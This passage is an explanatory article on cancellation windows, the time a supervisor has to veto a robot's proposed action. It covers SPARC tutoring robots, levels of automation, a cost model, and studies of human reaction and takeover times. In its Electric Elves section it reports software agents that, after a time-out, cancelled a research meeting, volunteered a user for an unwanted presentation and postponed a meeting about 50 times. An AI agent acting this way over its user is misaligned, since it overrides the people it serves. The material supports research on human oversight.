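# Cancellation windows in supervised robot learning: how long a supervisor has to stop a proposed action

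## What a cancellation window is and why its length matters

A cancellation window is the time between a robot announcing an action and carrying it out, during which a person can cancel the action. Designers use these windows with robots that learn a task while doing it. These robots make mistakes, so someone has to watch them, but a supervisor who had to order every action would be operating the robot by remote control. With a cancellation window, the robot acts on its own unless the supervisor objects in time.

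One such robot, described in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019), tutored children aged 8 to 10 as they played a game about food webs on a large touchscreen. The robot sat across the screen from the child, and an adult supervised it with a tablet. Suppose the child has just fed an animal, and the tablet shows that the robot is about to congratulate her. The robot will speak a moment later unless the adult presses cancel.

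That moment has to be long enough for the adult to notice the message, check what the child actually did, decide whether she deserves praise and reach the button. But the child keeps playing in the meantime, and praise that comes too late will seem to be for whatever she is doing by then, which may be a mistake.

### The loop, step by step

The method behind the tutoring robot is SPARC, short for Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies, which Emmanuel Senft and colleagues introduced in 2015. The robot starts as a blank slate and does only what its teacher tells it to. (Teacher and supervisor are the same person here.) Senft's doctoral thesis writes the method out as a loop:

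1. The teacher may select an action. If she does, the robot carries it out.
2. If she selects nothing, the learning algorithm may put forward an action of its own. This is a proposal, and the teacher sees it before anything happens.
3. The teacher has a time *t* in which to cancel. If she cancels, the robot drops the proposal. If *t* runs out, the robot acts, which is automatic execution.
4. The algorithm updates its policy, the rule that links situations to actions, and the loop starts again.

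The time *t* is the cancellation window. The SPARC papers call it the correction window.

In one minute of play from the tutoring study, the teacher accepted a suggestion from the robot at 16.9 seconds. At 20.6 seconds she rejected one by choosing a different action, and the robot executed and learned from only her choice. At 44.4 seconds she had the robot move the mouse closer to the wheat, and the child tried some other animals before feeding the wheat to the mouse. So the teacher can confirm, replace or initiate actions as well as cancel them. Confirming a proposal early makes the rest of the wait unnecessary, so the full delay applies to the proposals she leaves alone.

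The method depends on those proposals. Senft and colleagues wanted to reduce the teacher's work, so they had the robot treat any action she did not cancel as acceptable. This rule is called passive approval. As the policy improves, more proposals are right and fewer need a response. But the assumption is sometimes false. The teacher may be silent because she agrees, because she was looking at the child instead of the tablet, or because she had not yet reached the button. The robot cannot distinguish these cases. A wrong proposal that the robot carries out is a missed cancellation, and the robot can learn the error in step 4.

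### The alternatives

*From Evaluating to Teaching*, a position paper by Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, mentions that a robot could execute a proposed action immediately, after a short delay, or only once the teacher has approved it.

The last of these is explicit approval, in which the robot waits as long as it takes for the supervisor to say yes. This is like a cancellation window that never closes. It gives the best protection against wrong actions, because a distracted supervisor causes nothing worse than inactivity. However, the supervisor has to approve every action, including the right ones. Inactivity can also be an error, for example if the child needed help while the teacher was talking to somebody.

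A robot could also start without any announcement and leave the supervisor to interrupt it. Correct actions then begin at once, and the supervisor judges a real movement instead of a label on a screen. But stopping a moving robot can be difficult. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a design for robots in which a slower reasoning system directs faster control skills, considers a user who changes the goal while the robot is in the middle of a grasp. After requesting cancellation, the software must still confirm that the motion has ended and that the body is in a suitable holding state before it sends a conflicting command. Interrupting a robot that is speaking also can't take back what it has already said. Cancelling a proposal avoids these problems because the robot has not yet moved or spoken.

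The remaining option is for the teacher to score each action after the robot has done it, and for the learning algorithm to treat the score as a reward. Senft and colleagues grant that this needs only a very simple interface, but they object that the robot carries out every mistake before the teacher can respond, and that some settings carry a risk of physical or emotional harm. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it does matter when the robot is sitting across the table from a child.

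Like explicit approval, a cancellation window lets a supervisor stop an error before it happens. The supervisor also doesn't have to respond when the robot is right, as is the case with interruption and later feedback. But each action that proceeds without a response is delayed by the length of the window.

### Level 6

The arrangement is much older than SPARC. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and proposed a ten-level scale that runs from a human who does everything to a computer that ignores the human. At level 6, the computer selects an action and "informs human in plenty of time to stop it". According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't, and never meant the scale as guidance for designers.

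In later versions of the scale, the computer instead allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". This wording appears in a widely used 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, but Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, credits it to a 1992 work by Sheridan.

The difference in wording affects which systems count as level 6. "Plenty of time" requires an adequate window, which excludes a system that acts before its operator can react, whereas "restricted time" sets no minimum, so a veto period of a tenth of a second would qualify. Any SPARC robot fits the later wording, "restricted time", but whether it fits the original depends on the length of the window and on who is holding the tablet.

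Level 5 requires explicit approval before the computer executes its suggestion, while at level 7 the computer executes first and then informs the human. Level 6 becomes level 5 if the window grows without limit, and level 7 if it shrinks to nothing. According to Inagaki, the human keeps final authority up to level 5, but designs from level 6 on violate the principle of human-centred automation, which reserves that authority for people. This division makes sense for classifying systems by what happens when nobody responds, but it is too coarse for judging actual control because it puts a window of one minute and a window of a tenth of a second in the same class.

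The usual reason for replacing explicit approval with a right of veto is speed, and a simulation offers some evidence for this. Inagaki describes the study, which he, Furukawa and Niwa published in 2001, of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant. They modelled the closing of a valve at levels 5, 6 and 7, varying the reliability of the operators and the automation. Level 6, which has the veto window, gave the shortest expected completion time. But level 7 gave the lowest mental workload, even though passive approval is meant to spare the supervisor effort. A plausible explanation is that a right of veto saves button presses but still requires the operator to judge the action. The operators were simulated, and the study compared levels rather than window lengths, so its results are relevant to whether to have a window but offer little guidance on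 how long it should be.

### Two windows and three time scales

Besides its cancellation window, a proposed action has a validity window, the time during which it is still appropriate to the situation. This may be a few seconds for praise and is probably longer for a reminder of the rules.

Senft's thesis separates three time scales that interact during a cancellation window. The first is the time the robot needs to work out a proposal and perform the action. The second is the teacher's response time, which covers noticing the proposal, judging it and pressing the control. The third is how fast the task situation changes and makes proposals obsolete. A designer can speed up the robot's computation and improve the teacher's screen, but usually cannot change the pace of the task.

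Let *r* be the teacher's response time, *t* the length of the cancellation window, and *v* the part of the validity window that is left when the proposal appears. The teacher stops a wrong proposal only if *r* < *t*. A right proposal that she leaves alone starts in time only if *t* < *v*. For the arrangement to work in both cases, the three have to line up:

*r* < *t* < *v*

As an invented example, if praise stays fitting for four seconds and the teacher needs two, a three-second window works, but no window would work if praise stayed fitting for only a second and a half. A slow robot makes the problem worse, because the time it takes to work out the proposal is subtracted from *v* before the teacher has seen anything.

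The window should be short enough that right actions are still right when they happen and the robot does not seem sluggish, but long enough that the supervisor can catch wrong actions without staring at the tablet. Her response time *r* varies from one proposal to the next, so any finite window lets some errors through. Choosing its length means weighing those errors against the drawbacks of delay, which can be done with a formula.

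In some aviation emergencies, the gap between *r* and *v* is very small. According to Inagaki, when an engine fails during the takeoff roll, the pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to abort and begin to brake. A computer that announced "I am going to abort" and then waited for a veto could use up all of that time. Senft and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a partly autonomous car that detects an obstacle. The car may be unable to wait for approval before it brakes, but unnecessary emergency braking is also dangerous because it surprises other drivers. They call the timing of human oversight "a serious challenge" and suggest different forms of approval for different types of action. Other proposals base the window's length on the robot's confidence or let the supervisor set it.

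Sometimes the task determines when the window ends. Inagaki classifies a combat aircraft system as level 6 that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes over and flies the manoeuvre. The system can wait for the pilot only as long as the aircraft can still clear the terrain. A tutoring robot has no such hard limit. Its praise goes stale gradually, so somebody has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

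### Why only high-level actions fit

A controller moves a robot arm by sending its motors a rapid stream of small commands. At a hundred commands a second, a supervisor would have ten milliseconds to object to each one. Even with more time, most people couldn't judge whether a joint angle was right, but a teacher can quickly judge an action such as "congratulate the child". A cancellation window therefore has to apply to whole actions whose meaning the supervisor can recognise.

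Research on remote control also treats the whole action as the unit of control. In *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation*, Senft, Hagenow and colleagues (2021) let people direct a distant robot by choosing actions such as picking up, pulling or loosening, while a control loop on the robot's side handled the motion. Controlling whole actions tolerates delay, whereas directly controlling every movement requires constant attention and a fast, stable connection. Their robot was not learning from a supervisor, but the same reasoning applies to a cancellation window, because the window is a delay the designer adds on purpose.

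The robot also needs a representation of its next action that it can display. This can no longer be taken for granted, because vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, need not state an intended action. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) argues that such a model should first produce an explicit decision about which action comes next and whether to begin it now, and that the movement should follow from that decision. The paper addresses robots that start moving without a valid instruction, but a supervisor with a cancel button would need much the same thing, because without a stated intention the robot has no proposal to show her.

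Senft's thesis puts the resulting pace at no more than 0.5 actions a second, or one action every two seconds. Waiting and execution time limit this pace. If the robot handles one proposal at a time, and each takes *t* seconds of waiting and *d* seconds of execution, it can complete at most 1/(*t* + *d*) actions a second on passive approval. For the robot to reach half an action a second, waiting and execution together can take no more than two seconds. A three-second window would by itself keep the robot below one action every three seconds.

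This pace limits learning as well as behaviour. Senft and colleagues note that even at one example a second, a human teacher would need more than 250 hours to provide the millions of examples that deep learning needs. At half that rate, one million examples would take over 550 hours. The tutoring robot learned from about an hour and a half of teaching. Its algorithm needed so little partly because the teacher also marked which features of the game had led her to choose an action.

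Larger actions would give the supervisor fewer proposals to judge, but each judgement would cover more movement. Senft and colleagues note that longer stretches of autonomy leave people fewer chances to react to the unexpected. The cancellation window closes before the action begins, so if the child does something surprising halfway through a long explanation, the teacher has to interrupt a robot already in motion.

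## Calculating the best length of the window

A designer can use a simple model of the trade-off to calculate the best window length. The model below is an illustration, not a published result, and its example uses invented numbers that the designer would replace with measurements.

Let *W* be the length of the cancellation window, which appears as *t* in the SPARC loop. The supervisor's response time varies, so let *F*(*W*) be the probability that she responds within *W* seconds. Its slope, the density *f*(*W*), is the chance per second of a response arriving at that moment. A proposal is wrong with probability *p*. Executing a wrong action costs *L*, and each second of delay to a right action costs *c*. The supervisor cancels every wrong proposal that she responds to in time, and she leaves the right ones alone. The expected cost of a proposal is then

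*C*(*W*) = *pL*(1 − *F*(*W*)) + (1 − *p*)*cW*

A longer window reduces the first term, the loss from missed cancellations, but increases the second, the loss from waiting. In this model the supervisor never confirms a proposal early, so the robot waits for the whole window before carrying out each correct proposal.

Lengthening the window by a moment saves *pLf*(*W*) per second in errors and costs (1 − *p*)*c* per second in delay. The two balance where

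*f*(*W*) = (1 − *p*)*c* / (*pL*)

Response-time densities typically rise to a peak and then fall, so this equation usually has two solutions. The solution on the rising side is a local worst case, because the robot has waited but most of the responses are still to come. The solution on the falling side is the best nonzero window, but the designer still has to compare it with *W* = 0, since having no window may be better.

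### A worked example

Suppose response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.2 seconds and a spread parameter (sigma) of 0.4. About two thirds of responses then take between 0.8 and 1.8 seconds, with a long tail of later ones. Suppose also that one proposal in ten is wrong (*p* = 0.1), and that a wrong action is as bad as delaying a right one by 20 seconds (*L* = 20, *c* = 1). The balance condition becomes *f*(*W*) = 0.9/2 = 0.45, which holds at 0.64 seconds, where *f* is rising, and at 1.64 seconds, where it is falling.

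| Window | Wrong actions stopped | Cost of errors | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.64 s | 6% | 1.88 | 0.58 | 2.46 |
| 1 s | 32% | 1.35 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| 1.64 s | 78% | 0.43 | 1.48 | 1.91 |
| 2 s | 90% | 0.20 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 3 s | 99% | 0.02 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Explicit approval | 100% | 0 | 1.17 | 1.17 plus the effort of confirming |

The best window stops 78% of the wrong actions and gives a loss of 1.91, compared with 2.00 for executing every action immediately, a reduction of less than 5%. Only windows between about 1.3 and 2.0 seconds do better than no window. A one-second window does worse than none because it delays every right action and still lets two thirds of the wrong ones through.

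The result is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the median response took 1.3 seconds instead of 1.2, the best choice would be no window. If the penalty for delay rose by a little over 6%, the best window would drop from 1.6 seconds straight to zero.

Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, proved that a closely related problem has this jump. They considered an operator who has to decide what a series of camera feeds shows. Her chance of being right follows an S-shaped curve as she spends longer on a feed, while every waiting feed loses value. The best time is either zero or the point where the curve's slope has passed its peak and fallen to equal the penalty for delay. As the penalty rises, the best time shrinks to a critical value and then jumps to zero. *F*(*W*) is also S-shaped, so the same mathematics applies to a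 cancellation window.

In their queue, unlike in the simple model, each second spent on one task delays all the others, so the penalty grows with the number waiting. If three proposals are held up behind the current one, the penalty per second is four times as large, which would rule out any window in the example.

Explicit approval looks much better in the table than any window. The mean response time is 1.30 seconds, and a right action waits only until the supervisor says yes, so the average delay per proposal is 0.9 × 1.30 = 1.17 seconds. But she has to confirm the nine proposals in ten that she could have left alone under passive approval. Passive approval is better only if confirming a proposal, apart from judging it, which she must do under either rule, is as much of a burden as more than about 0.8 seconds of delay. A tap may be less of a burden than that for a teacher who is already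 holding the tablet, but far more for someone whose hands are busy.

### A supervisor who looks away

So far the supervisor has seen every proposal. Suppose instead that she is watching only a fraction *a* of the time, and that when she is looking away she does not look back before the window closes. The probability of stopping a wrong action falls from *F*(*W*) to *aF*(*W*), and the balance condition becomes

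*f*(*W*) = (1 − *p*)*c* / (*apL*)

With *a* = 0.8 and the other values unchanged, the best nonzero window is 1.51 seconds. It stops 57% of the wrong actions, but the loss is 2.21, higher than the 2.00 with no window. In this example, a window reduces the loss only if the supervisor is watching at least 94% of the time.

Inattention therefore makes the best window shorter. Under these assumptions, giving a distracted supervisor more time helps only when she is watching, but it delays right actions whether she is watching or not.

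When errors are serious, a window can still be worthwhile with a distracted supervisor. If a wrong action costs 100 instead of 20, immediate execution costs 10 per proposal, and the best window, 2.3 seconds, costs about 4.5. Of that, 2.0 comes from the 20% of wrong proposals that she never sees. No window length removes this part, but a sound that draws her attention to the tablet might.

The assumption that the supervisor won't look back in time to stop the action is pessimistic. If she glances away for only two or three seconds, a longer window will catch some of her late responses. The density of response times then has a second peak, and the designer has to compare the best window length after each peak with having no window.

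When an action needs explicit approval, a supervisor's inattention delays it. In the base case, if we ignore the effort of confirming, explicit approval is still better than immediate execution as long as a supervisor who was looking away takes no more than about 4.6 seconds, on average, to look back.

Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, described the same dependence on attention for mobile robots. Their "neglect curve" plots a robot's effectiveness against how long its operator has ignored it. The effectiveness of a remotely driven robot starts high and drops almost at once, while that of a fully autonomous robot starts lower but stays level. They treated neglect as a self-imposed time delay, like the lag in a radio link, and advised choosing a degree of autonomy to match it. By that reasoning, designers should use the operator's attention to decide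 whether a robot has a cancellation window before they adjust its length.

### When the action expires first

A steady loss per second poorly describes the effect of delaying an action that expires. The cancellation window must still close before the validity window *v* does, whatever length the balance condition gives.

Shortening the window so that it ends while the action is still fitting is not always better than having no window. If praise stays fitting for 1.5 seconds, a window just under that length gives a loss of about 1.93 in the base case, slightly better than no window. If praise stays fitting for only 1.2 seconds, the longest window that fits gives a loss of 2.08, which is worse than immediate execution. When *v* varies from one proposal to the next, the designer can add a term (1 − *p*)*SG*(*W*), where *G*(*W*) is the probability that a right action has expired by time *W* and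 *S* is the loss from performing it anyway.

When no window suits both the supervisor and the task, the robot can act at once if mistakes do little harm. If they do serious harm, the proposal should lapse at the end of its validity window unless the supervisor has approved it. The robot then misses some right actions, but it never takes a wrong one that the supervisor hasn't seen.

The designer can also try to change the timing. A robot that anticipates the situation can propose its action earlier. If it cannot do so, it can let the supervisor select the action, as SPARC already allows. The designer could also rearrange the task to allow more time.

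### Ask, wait, then act

The published theory closest to this model concerns software assistants rather than robots. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied an agent that passes a decision to a person, waits for a computed time, and then either decides for itself or arranges a postponement. They call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy, and write H(5)A for asking the human, waiting up to five minutes and then letting the agent decide. The letter *D* stands for a change in arrangements with other people, such as moving a meeting, which has a downside but makes the decision less urgent.

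The value of a strategy depends on who decides and when. A decision made at time *t* is worth its expected quality *Q*(*t*) minus the cost *K*(*t*) of having waited that long. (The letters here differ from those in the paper, to match the model above.) Averaging over the possible times of the decision gives the expected utility:

*EU* = ∫₀^∞ *f*(*t*) [*Q*(*t*) − *K*(*t*)] d*t*

For the plan "ask, wait until *T*, then act", with constant decision quality *Q*ₕ for the human and *Q*ₐ for the agent, this becomes

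*EU*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *K*(*t*)] d*t* + (1 − *F*(*T*)) [*Q*ₐ − *K*(*T*)]

The integral covers the cases in which the person answers in time. The last term covers those in which she does not and the agent makes its own, usually poorer, decision. Setting the derivative to zero gives the moment to stop waiting:

[*f*(*T*) / (1 − *F*(*T*))] × (*Q*ₕ − *Q*ₐ) = *K*′(*T*)

The fraction on the left is the chance per minute that an answer arrives now, given that none has come yet. The agent should keep waiting as long as this chance, multiplied by the advantage of the human's decision, exceeds the rate at which the loss from waiting grows.

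In the paper's worked example, a person is equally likely to answer in any minute, at rate *ρ*, and the cost of waiting grows exponentially as *K*(*t*) = *ωe*^(*ωt*). The best time limit is then

*T* = (1/*ω*) ln[*ρ*(*Q*ₕ − *Q*ₐ)/*ω*²]

or zero if this comes out negative. To take invented values, let *ω* be 0.3 per minute and the human's advantage 10. Someone who answers in five minutes on average should get about ten minutes. Someone who takes an hour on average should get only two, because each further minute is so unlikely to bring a reply. If the human's advantage were 1 instead of 10, the faster person's limit would drop to under three minutes.

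Scerri and colleagues prove three results about when each kind of step is worth including. The first is that the agent should eventually take back control if, at some point, the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the human's decision. So if the harm from delay grows at a constant rate and the chance of an answer never changes, an agent that has handed over a decision should wait indefinitely. If waiting was worthwhile at the start, it remains worthwhile, because the expected harm and benefit of waiting longer stay the same.

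Second, a postponement is worthwhile only if it reduces expected waiting costs by more than its own cost. In the worked example, it helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because a person who is almost certain to reply soon doesn't need the extra time, and one who will probably never reply won't use it. Finally, any number of postponements can be optimal, depending on the costs and response times.

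Silence during a cancellation window is evidence that the proposal is right, whereas in the theory of Scerri and colleagues it gives the agent no information about whether its own decision would be right. In the base case above, a proposal that has gone 1.64 seconds without a cancellation has only a 2.4% chance of being wrong, down from 10%. But gaining this information delays every right proposal by the full window. For this reason the cost model gives a finite window even with a constant cost of delay, whereas the best wait in Scerri and colleagues' theory can be infinite.

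An optional confirm button brings the two closer together. If the inattentive supervisor from the earlier example confirmed right proposals as soon as she had judged them, the best window would rise from 1.51 to about 2.2 seconds and the loss would fall from 2.21 to 1.81, not counting the effort of confirming. The window would then be better than immediate execution, provided that this effort counts for less than about 0.3 seconds of delay. The tutoring robot's tablet let the teacher confirm actions early, so the simple model probably overstates how long the robot's right actions had to wait.

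### The five-minute time-out

Scerri and colleagues developed their theory after a fixed time limit failed in daily use. Their system, Electric Elves (E-Elves), gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software agent called Friday. One of Friday's tasks was to tell colleagues whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user was usually the better judge of this, but might be away from her desk while her colleagues waited in the meeting room.

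The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask its user, then waited indefinitely for a reply. When no answer came, colleagues turned up to meetings and wasted their time. The developers added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday made the decision itself. Performance improved, but when the system ran around the clock, one Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a time-out forced it to choose. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, although this came from a learned rule that ignored the nuisance to others rather than from the time limit.

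The theory explains why a five-minute limit could not suit every case. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation, an hour to answer one on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. The stakes also varied, and a fixed limit worked well when Friday's decision was nearly as good as the user's but badly when the user's was ten times better.

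The replacement was a Markov decision process, a standard method of planning under uncertainty. It calculated the best step for each of 2,800 possible states of a meeting, taking into account the time and the user's location. Friday could ask, wait, postpone or announce a decision, and could change its plan if the user moved. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the expected utility was 14.8 if Friday decided alone, −277 if it waited indefinitely, and 41.9 if it asked before taking back control. For a large meeting in which the user had a passive part and was away from the department, asking first and deciding alone both had an expected utility of 14.6.

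Ten people used E-Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays on its own. After the new method replaced the old one, none of the serious mistakes recurred. In most of the remaining errors, the agent asked the user a few minutes too early. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late.

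This is decent evidence against using one time limit for decisions that differ as much as these, but weaker evidence for the computed times. The paper compares results before and after the change in a single group, which included at least two of its three authors. The new version also changed Friday's whole way of deciding, not just how long it waited. The waits were minutes or days long, whereas a supervised robot usually has seconds.

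E-Elves also ran auctions to choose presenters, and had to decide when to stop waiting for bids. The stakes and the pattern of responses hardly changed from one auction to the next. The developers replaced the planner with three lines of code that waited for a computed time and then acted. In the logs of three auctions, the planner had closed bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left. A replay of those logs showed that the short rule would have closed it with 26%, 20% and 23% left. So a fixed window can be nearly as good as an elaborate calculation if the supervisor, the stakes and the pace of the task stay much the same.

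### Later models

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy* assumes that a person's answer is final. *Improving Adjustable Autonomy Strategies for Time Critical Domains* (2009) extended the approach to cases where the human and the agent disagree and must resolve the inconsistency. It also replaced fixed time steps with continuous time and let the agent interrupt an action at any point, which matters when a delay of a second or two can affect the outcome. It tested the extended approach in a simulation of disaster response.

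*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) classifies software agents that analyse data with people by whether they act immediately, wait for a fixed time, wait for a time computed from some measure, or wait until another agent acknowledges the action. For a supervised robot, these correspond to immediate execution, a fixed window, an adjustable window and explicit approval.

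The newest model, from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), has one person overseeing several AI agents. Each agent can search for missing information, ask the person, or work on parts of its task that don't depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns separate costs to delay, searching, interrupting the person and having her answer. Of these, the cost model above includes only delay, and it assigns no cost to the supervisor's attention until she has to confirm something.

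Wang and colleagues prove that no rule based only on each agent's own situation can be optimal, because the same person has to answer every agent's questions. Their method instead estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was within 0.07% of the optimum on average, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. This suggests that a cancellation window suited to one robot may be too short when the supervisor has three, since her response time then depends on what the other two are proposing.

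They also found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because it loses less while it waits. A robot could likewise use its cancellation window for other work, such as planning the movement or loading the speech it is about to deliver. It would then lose less with each second of waiting, so the window could be longer. But in their model a question stays open until the person answers it or the agent finds the information itself, so silence never counts as consent. Few published calculations cover a veto that expires.

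## How long people need to notice, judge and stop

The worked example assumed a median response time of 1.2 seconds for the supervisor. Psychologists have timed human responses since the nineteenth century, mostly in tasks much simpler than supervising a robot, and their figures show how fast people can respond at best. Drivers and robot supervisors are usually much slower.

### Reaction times in the laboratory

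The simplest measure is how long people take to press a button when something appears on a screen. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 volunteers in New Zealand, aged 18 to 65, who each responded to 120 flashes of a bull's-eye. The mean reaction time was 231 milliseconds. The researchers used a finger-tapping test to estimate how long the movement took, and subtracting that left 131 milliseconds for detecting the stimulus.

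In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), the same team gave 1,466 people from the same group a task that required judgement. They pressed one mouse button for a blue P and the other for an orange P, a blue F or an orange F. Their mean response time was 550 milliseconds, 319 milliseconds longer than in the simple task. They needed the extra time to tell the letters apart and choose a button, so even this easy judgement took longer than noticing and pressing combined. Their times also varied more from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 162 milliseconds, compared with 40 in the simple task.

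People took 527 milliseconds to reject a letter that had nothing in common with the target, and about 575 milliseconds to reject one that had the same colour or shape. A supervisor may likewise need longer to reject a nearly right proposal than an obviously wrong one.

Another task measures how quickly people can hold back something they are about to do. In the stop-signal task, a person presses a key to show which way an arrow points, but on about a quarter of the trials a signal soon after the arrow tells her not to press. Nobody can time a key press that doesn't happen, so researchers infer the stopping time from a model by Gordon Logan and William Cowan, which Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, explain. The arrow starts a "go" process and the signal starts a "stop" process. The two race independently, and she presses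 the key only if "go" finishes first. If *G* is the time of an ordinary response, *D* the delay before the signal and *S* the stopping time, then

P(she presses anyway) = P(*G* < *D* + *S*)

Suppose a person's median ordinary response takes 550 milliseconds, and she fails to stop half the time when the stop signal comes 320 milliseconds after the arrow. Then the signal delay (*D*) plus her stopping time (*S*) must be about 550 milliseconds, so stopping takes her about 230 milliseconds.

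Michel, Garnier-Allain and colleagues (2026) measured stopping and response times in *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control*. They recruited 144 psychology students and excluded 12 whose results did not meet the test's requirements. Stopping took 231 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 36 milliseconds between people, and ordinary responses took 554 milliseconds.

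Some stop signals have no effect. Sebastian, Forstmann and Matzke (2025), in *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway recruitment*, used a model to estimate how often this happened in 113 healthy adults who heard a tone as the stop signal. On average, 10.5% of the signals never started the stopping process. When the process did start, stopping took 169 milliseconds. Individual estimates of the failure rate ranged from 2.5% to 45%, but the extremes are rough because each person had only 32 stop trials. The researchers interpret these failures as lapses of attention.

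A cancellation window is also a race, with the robot's timer in place of the "go" process. The timer always finishes when the window closes, and the supervisor stops the action if she responds before then. If she never starts responding, the lapse has the same effect in the cost model as looking away. However, each stop trial lasted only about a second. A supervisor with a window of several seconds has time to recover from a brief lapse, so the 10.5% figure should not be used in the model without adjustment.

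The cancellation window should be longer than these laboratory times. The participants knew exactly what signal to expect and what it meant, and they were ready to press. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend an obvious stop signal so that perceiving it adds little to the measured time. The tutoring robot's supervisor had to check what the child had just done before she could judge a proposal. She also had to start a movement to cancel, whereas someone in the stop-signal task only holds one back. Choice reaction time is therefore the closer comparison, and by that measure a window of 600 milliseconds would barely be enough for sorting coloured letters.

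### Drivers taking back control

A more realistic comparison is a driver taking over from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. Takeover time ran from an alert or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

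The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, about five times the choice reaction time, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest condition, the car gave its driver a 60-second countdown.

To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
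|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Sound instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| More time available | +1.35 s |

The figures for closed eyes, sound, vibration and anticipation each come from five studies or fewer.

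A second task slowed drivers much more if it occupied their hands. In another experiment, people took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the alert. A supervisor already holding the tablet with the cancel button therefore has an advantage. Someone steadying a patient with both hands may need an extra second or more, however closely she is watching the robot.

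Drivers took longer to respond when they had more time, which complicates the cost model's assumption that changing the window does not change how fast the supervisor responds. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds in studies that allowed 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers with more time may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. Similarly, a supervisor who can see that she has five seconds may take a second look at the child.

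A longer window could therefore catch fewer additional errors than the model predicts. It would probably still catch some, because the gap between the mean response and the deadline grew from 1.9 to 4.0 seconds across those four groups of studies. But a designer can't safely use responses measured with a three-second window to predict what would happen with an eight-second one.

Other reviews support these findings on alerts and time limits. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeover requests shortened the response by 64.7%, and that head-up displays, which put information in the driver's line of sight, shortened it by 14.8%. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from having an alert, 0.58 seconds on average, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. *Towards Safe and Comfortable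 Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, notes that allowing too little time makes a takeover less safe and less comfortable, while allowing too much makes drivers less alert.

### Why the mean is not enough

If the window equals the mean response time, the supervisor would respond too late to stop a large share of wrong proposals. With a mean of 2.72 seconds and the same lognormal shape as in the worked example, 42% of wrong proposals would go through. Stopping 95% of them would require a window of 4.8 seconds, and stopping 99% would require 6.4 seconds.

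Whether the last few per cent of responses are worth waiting for depends on how harmful a missed stop would be compared with a longer delay. Either way, the designer has to know how many responses would arrive after each possible window closes.

Published studies often leave out the slowest responses. In the letter task, responses later than 1.25 seconds counted as omissions, which occurred on 2.7% of trials. In the driving studies, the reported means excluded drivers who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues note that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and say that their analysis can't establish how much time would be safe. They found that response times varied more in conditions with longer means (a correlation of 0.82), so anything that slows supervisors on average probably makes their slowest responses slower too.

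A designer testing a robot should record the wrong proposals that nobody cancelled, as well as how long each cancellation took. Looking at each supervisor separately is also better, since an average can hide one person who often responds too late. Even 100 wrong proposals give only a rough idea of the slowest response times, because the slowest 1% is a single response.

### People watching robots

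Intervention studies come closer to supervised robot learning, but the people watching had to work out from the robots' movements whether something was wrong, because the robots did not announce an action and wait.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Each watched the same four recorded missions, in which the robot got stuck or missed an unexplored passage, and could intervene once per mission by setting a new point for it to drive to. The researchers timed each intervention relative to the moment when the robot had spent ten seconds at the place where it failed.

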